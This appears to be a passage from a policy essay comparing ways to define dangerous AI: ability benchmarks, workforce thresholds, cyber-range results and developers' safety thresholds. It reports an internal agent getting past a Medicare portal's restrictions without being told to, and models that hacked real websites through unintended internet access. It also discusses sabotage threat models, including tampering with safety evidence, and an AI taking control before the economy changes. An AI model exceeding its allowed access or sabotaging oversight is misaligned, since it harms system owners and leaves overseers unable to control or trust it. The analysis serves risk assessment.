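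Those scores are well below 99.9%, and much of the gap is probably because the games have fixed rules and show when a player has won a level, whereas a client may change the brief halfway through or reject a design for reasons that are hard to put into words. ARC Prize itself says that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that an AI is AGI.

### Abilities as a substitute for work

Tests of ability have the same validity problem as the bar exam, because skills that go together in people may not go together in a machine. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that AI reasons well mainly in fields it has trained on, whereas people can reason about things they know little about. If so, an AI that scores well on reasoning puzzles may not reason well about tax law. Speed is also awkward to score. GPT-5 got only three of the ten points for speed because it was slow with images and sound. It could write far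 faster than any person, but the score gives no credit for being better than a well-educated adult.

Keeping questions secret only partly protects a benchmark from models that have trained on similar ones. When Gemini 3 attempted an earlier ARC benchmark, it used the benchmark's mapping of numbers to colours, which the instructions hadn't mentioned. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data probably included a lot of ARC data. A model can learn a type of puzzle from public examples and then solve the private ones without much of the ability they are meant to measure.

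However, ability scores don't depend on the job market. If bookkeepers' wages halve, or a law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, an AI's score stays the same. A company can also test a model before anyone uses it. The $100 billion profit test had neither advantage, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Developers and forecasters can also see from an ability profile what is still missing, as they could from the zero on memory, while a low automation rate shows only that clients would reject the work.

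However, a definition based on abilities is less closely connected to work and to danger. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to establish how each ability affects performance in real tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer their score as a forecast of automation, and they use separate terms for *Replacement AI*, which makes human labour economically obsolete, and *Recursive AI*, which can do all of AI research without people. An AI doesn't need to recognise rhythms or draw circles quickly to improve its own code, so Recursive AI could arrive while the score was still well below 100%. A government that wanted warning of Recursive AI would do better to watch a few abilities, such as planning and learning, than the total score.

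## Cyber capability in 2026: a hazard set against the workforce thresholds

Hacking is a useful test of whether definitions based on work also track danger, because there are results from 2026 with known dates for both hacking and work. For a workforce threshold to serve as a warning, AI should get close to it before it can break into well-defended computer networks. By most of the workforce measures available in 2026, AI could break into such networks before it got close to the threshold.

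### The Zero Energy test

The clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network it has built. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, helped review the network's security. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI did not plant a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI told each AI agent to take administrative control of the company's research systems and gave it no other guidance.

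| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be fairly likely if the true success rate were somewhat below 100%, but unlikely if it were below about 78%. All the runs were on the same network, so they can't show what share of other networks the model could break into.

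No model had finished AISI's earlier test, which simulated a small and weakly defended company, until April. AISI reported at the time that Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

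AISI had already underestimated the pace of progress once. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February the estimate was 4.7 months, at an 80% success rate. The revision raises the implied growth in task length over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold.

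Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network's machines had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. The models had no login details, but a configuration error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise". The test is therefore better evidence of what the models can do once they have a foothold than of whether they could get one.

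The security company Irregular also found limits when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the hardest category. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the AISI result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

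### The breach of the Medicare portal

By then an AI agent had broken into a real government system without anybody telling it to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and got past the portal's restrictions. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the portal's internal files and left a small test file on the server.

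OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, so the direct damage seems to have been small, but nobody noticed the breach for weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the email went unread in a public inbox for almost 36 hours. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

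Attacks by people using AI have done more visible damage. In late 2026 an attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and some services were still offline a week later. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham described the attack as "AI-enabled", which could mean anything from help with one step to an AI running the whole attack. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That rise seems too large to be explained just by victims becoming quicker to suspect AI, though they may have.

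### The workforce measures in the same months

AI could not replace most workers when this happened. US payroll records up to June, the month of the Medicare breach, showed no economy-wide job losses. In July, human judges rejected 84% of the best AI agent's projects on the Remote Labor Index. In October, OpenAI's agents could finish only 35% of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help.

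The contrast also appears within a single model. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run it completed, but scored 41.4% on the workflow test AutomationBench.

GDPval is the main exception. The best model had passed 50% by February, so a threshold of parity on GDPval would have given a warning before the Medicare breach. But the timing would have been mostly luck, because an AI's ability to prepare a good sales quote reveals little about whether it can break into a health portal. Officials who saw AI pass the threshold wouldn't have known which danger to prepare for.

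AI hacking can become dangerous long before AI is good enough to employ, because an attacker can fail many times and still do harm. Suppose an AI succeeds at 5% of what it tries. That rate would be far too low for a job like bookkeeping. But if the AI tries to break into 100 networks, and its chances on each are independent, it has a more than 99% chance of getting into at least one. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 100 attempts would come to $16,800. Hacking also tends to give quick feedback, since it is usually clear whether an attempt to get into a system has worked. Redwood Research found that AI was much better at programming tasks with this property.

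These differences make it sensible to define a cyber threshold by what AI can do to its targets, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. The definition doesn't depend on whether a human expert could do the same, or do it faster. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level, and it increased its testing of safeguards.

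### Many workers replaced, little access

A workforce threshold can also give a false alarm. Suppose AI takes over reading invoices, insurance claims and application forms, and replaces 10% of American workers, or about 15 million people. Each copy processes one document, fills in a fixed set of boxes and has no internet connection. The economic change would be huge, and governments might have to support the people who lost their jobs, but the AI would have almost no way to break into a network or resist being shut down. A safety policy triggered at 10% of the workforce would still require the company to guard against this software trying to seize power.

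Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for sabotage by AI, which doesn't depend on whether the AI can match human staff. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for pursuing goals on their own and for subterfuge. Together, these traits must make it plausible that the AI could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For now, Anthropic thinks this mainly concerns AI used inside AI companies, where it could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety.

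The form-reading AI would be well below this threshold, despite replacing 15 million people. An AI that reviews code and manages training runs at one AI company might be above it, even if the company hadn't replaced any engineers. The company could also reduce the risk, for example by taking away the AI's permission to change training data. This wouldn't make the AI less capable, so it wouldn't affect a measure of task parity or workforce share.

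Anthropic recommends that once an AI reaches the threshold, its developer make a strong argument that the AI won't carry out such sabotage. At first the argument can be fairly simple and rely on what the AI can't do. As AI improves, the developer would need other evidence, such as close monitoring, limits on which systems the AI can reach, and tests showing that it isn't inclined to deceive people.

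Nobody has defined "highly relied on", "extensive" or "moderate" with numbers, so the threshold would be as hard to use in a contract as OpenAI's Charter. An auditor could make it more concrete by listing which systems an AI can change and how many of its changes take effect before a person checks them. Workforce figures would help measure reliance. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code, for example, shows that the company relies on it heavily, but not how easily Claude could get something harmful past its reviewers.

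The Medicare agent probably wouldn't have met the threshold either. It had internet access and considerable autonomy, but nobody relied on it for anything critical, and reading a statistics portal doesn't raise the risk of a global catastrophe. It also didn't appear to intend harm and was only trying to answer a question. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's August Risk Report for concentrating on AI that intends to cause damage, when recent failures at OpenAI had mostly involved damage done while pursuing another goal.

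He also doubts that Anthropic would notice such behaviour in time. By his account, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after the incidents at OpenAI. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a company that checked 1,000 random runs would have about a 2% chance of seeing a case. Behaviour this rare can still matter when companies run agents billions of times.

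Anthropic's Risk Report covers sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but not cyberattacks as a danger in their own right. Mowshowitz understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to belong on that list, but he finds the omission odd.

### Replacing a few hundred experts

Anthropic has moved its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons towards task parity. Before May 2026 the threshold depended on whether AI could "significantly help" people make such weapons. It now requires AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main obstacle. The AI must enable a well-funded team to do work that would otherwise require hiring one of a small number (for example, hundreds) of world-leading specialists. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best models of 2023.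 The weapons must be capable of causing events at least as bad as COVID-19.

This parity test compares AI with one of the smallest groups of people in any definition of dangerous AI. Even if there were 300 such specialists, all working in the United States, they would make up about two in every million American workers. AI could replace them all without visibly changing the share of the workforce it can replace. The threshold can still track danger reasonably well, because Anthropic chose the group for the harm its expertise could do.

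"Significantly help" was also a poor test in some ways. Textbooks and search engines help too, and careful reviewers could disagree about how much help is significant. Substituting for a specialist is easier to picture and, at least in principle, easier to test. Anthropic says it revised the wording so that the threshold would better match the danger it is concerned about.

Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that scenario. An AI might make existing experts more effective without being able to replace any of them. Suppose ten hostile groups trying to build a weapon have each recruited a specialist, and each group has a 1% chance of success. An AI that tripled those chances would raise the expected number of successful groups from 0.1 to 0.3, yet it might not count as a substitute for any of the specialists. METR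 makes a similar point about research, which AI can speed up dramatically before it automates all of it.

Anthropic still uses the older kind of wording for known weapons, where the threshold is AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic could also use both tests for new weapons, with lighter precautions for AI that only helps.

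### GDP and the point of no return

If a share of jobs is a late signal, the size of the economy may be an even later one. Daniel Kokotajlo argued this in 2020 in *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds*, several years before *AI 2027*. Forecasters often used economic growth to describe the arrival of advanced AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% normally, so a slow takeoff by this definition would seem to give years of obvious warning.

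Kokotajlo objected that the important date is the *point of no return*, when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. That could come before economic growth speeds up. AI might gain decisive influence through a few abilities, such as persuasion, hacking or research, while most businesses were still working out how to use it. Growth requires products, customers and often new factories, but an AI might not need any of these to take control of computers or people. Cotra concedes that it would not have to be self-sufficient first either.

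Epoch AI's pessimistic scenario, in which automating all remote work only roughly doubles the economy, strengthens his case. If the doubling took ten years, growth would average about 7% a year. Statisticians would see a strong boom while AI did nearly all the world's programming, research and office administration.

The events of 2026 fit Kokotajlo's argument but don't prove it. The breach in Australia and the attack on a British ministry would barely affect either country's GDP, but neither was close to a point of no return. The point of no return also can't replace GDP as an operational definition, because nobody could observe it as it passed and historians might disagree about when it had happened. A policy would need to rely on earlier, measurable signs, such as success against well-defended networks or the pace of AI research.

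### Whether danger depends on deployment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new methods, especially where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to affect the world, and argue that people can decide how much power to give it. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they add that no level of capability will bring sudden effects by itself, and that the risk depends on how people deploy the technology.

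If they are right, a definition based on what AI could do in a laboratory is a poor guide to danger, and a measure of deployment, such as the share of work that AI actually does, would be better. Regulators could use it to see where companies had handed over decisions, and it would rise slowly enough for them to respond. This seems correct for harms that come from widespread use, such as unemployment or unfair decisions about benefits, because even an AI that could process every benefit claim in Britain can't treat any claimant unfairly until an office uses it.

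The Medicare breach supports part of their argument. Capability alone did not cause it, because an equally capable agent without internet access couldn't have reached the portal. But the agent was deployed inside OpenAI, in one of billions of test and training runs. It hadn't replaced anyone, and no survey of employers would have counted it. Workforce measures record whose work AI agents do, but a deployment measure useful here would have to record what the agents can reach and who is watching them.

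Narayanan and Kapoor also think the best defences against misuse are often outside the AI model. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have tended to help defenders, who can repair the flaws before anyone exploits them. After the Zero Energy result, Haigh similarly advised British organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, repair flaws within hours and practise recovering from an attack. Few organisations repair flaws that quickly, and the unread email in Canberra suggests that some of the delay isn't technical.

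The case for judging AI by its deployment is strongest while a developer can decide who uses a model and with what safeguards. Developers may not keep that control over hacking abilities for long. Help Net Security quotes Haigh's estimate that models anyone can download lag four to six months behind the best ones, so downloadable models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's will probably be available during 2027. OpenAI can restrict Astra's most powerful functions to a small group of testers, but nobody will be able to restrict a model that attackers run on their own computers.
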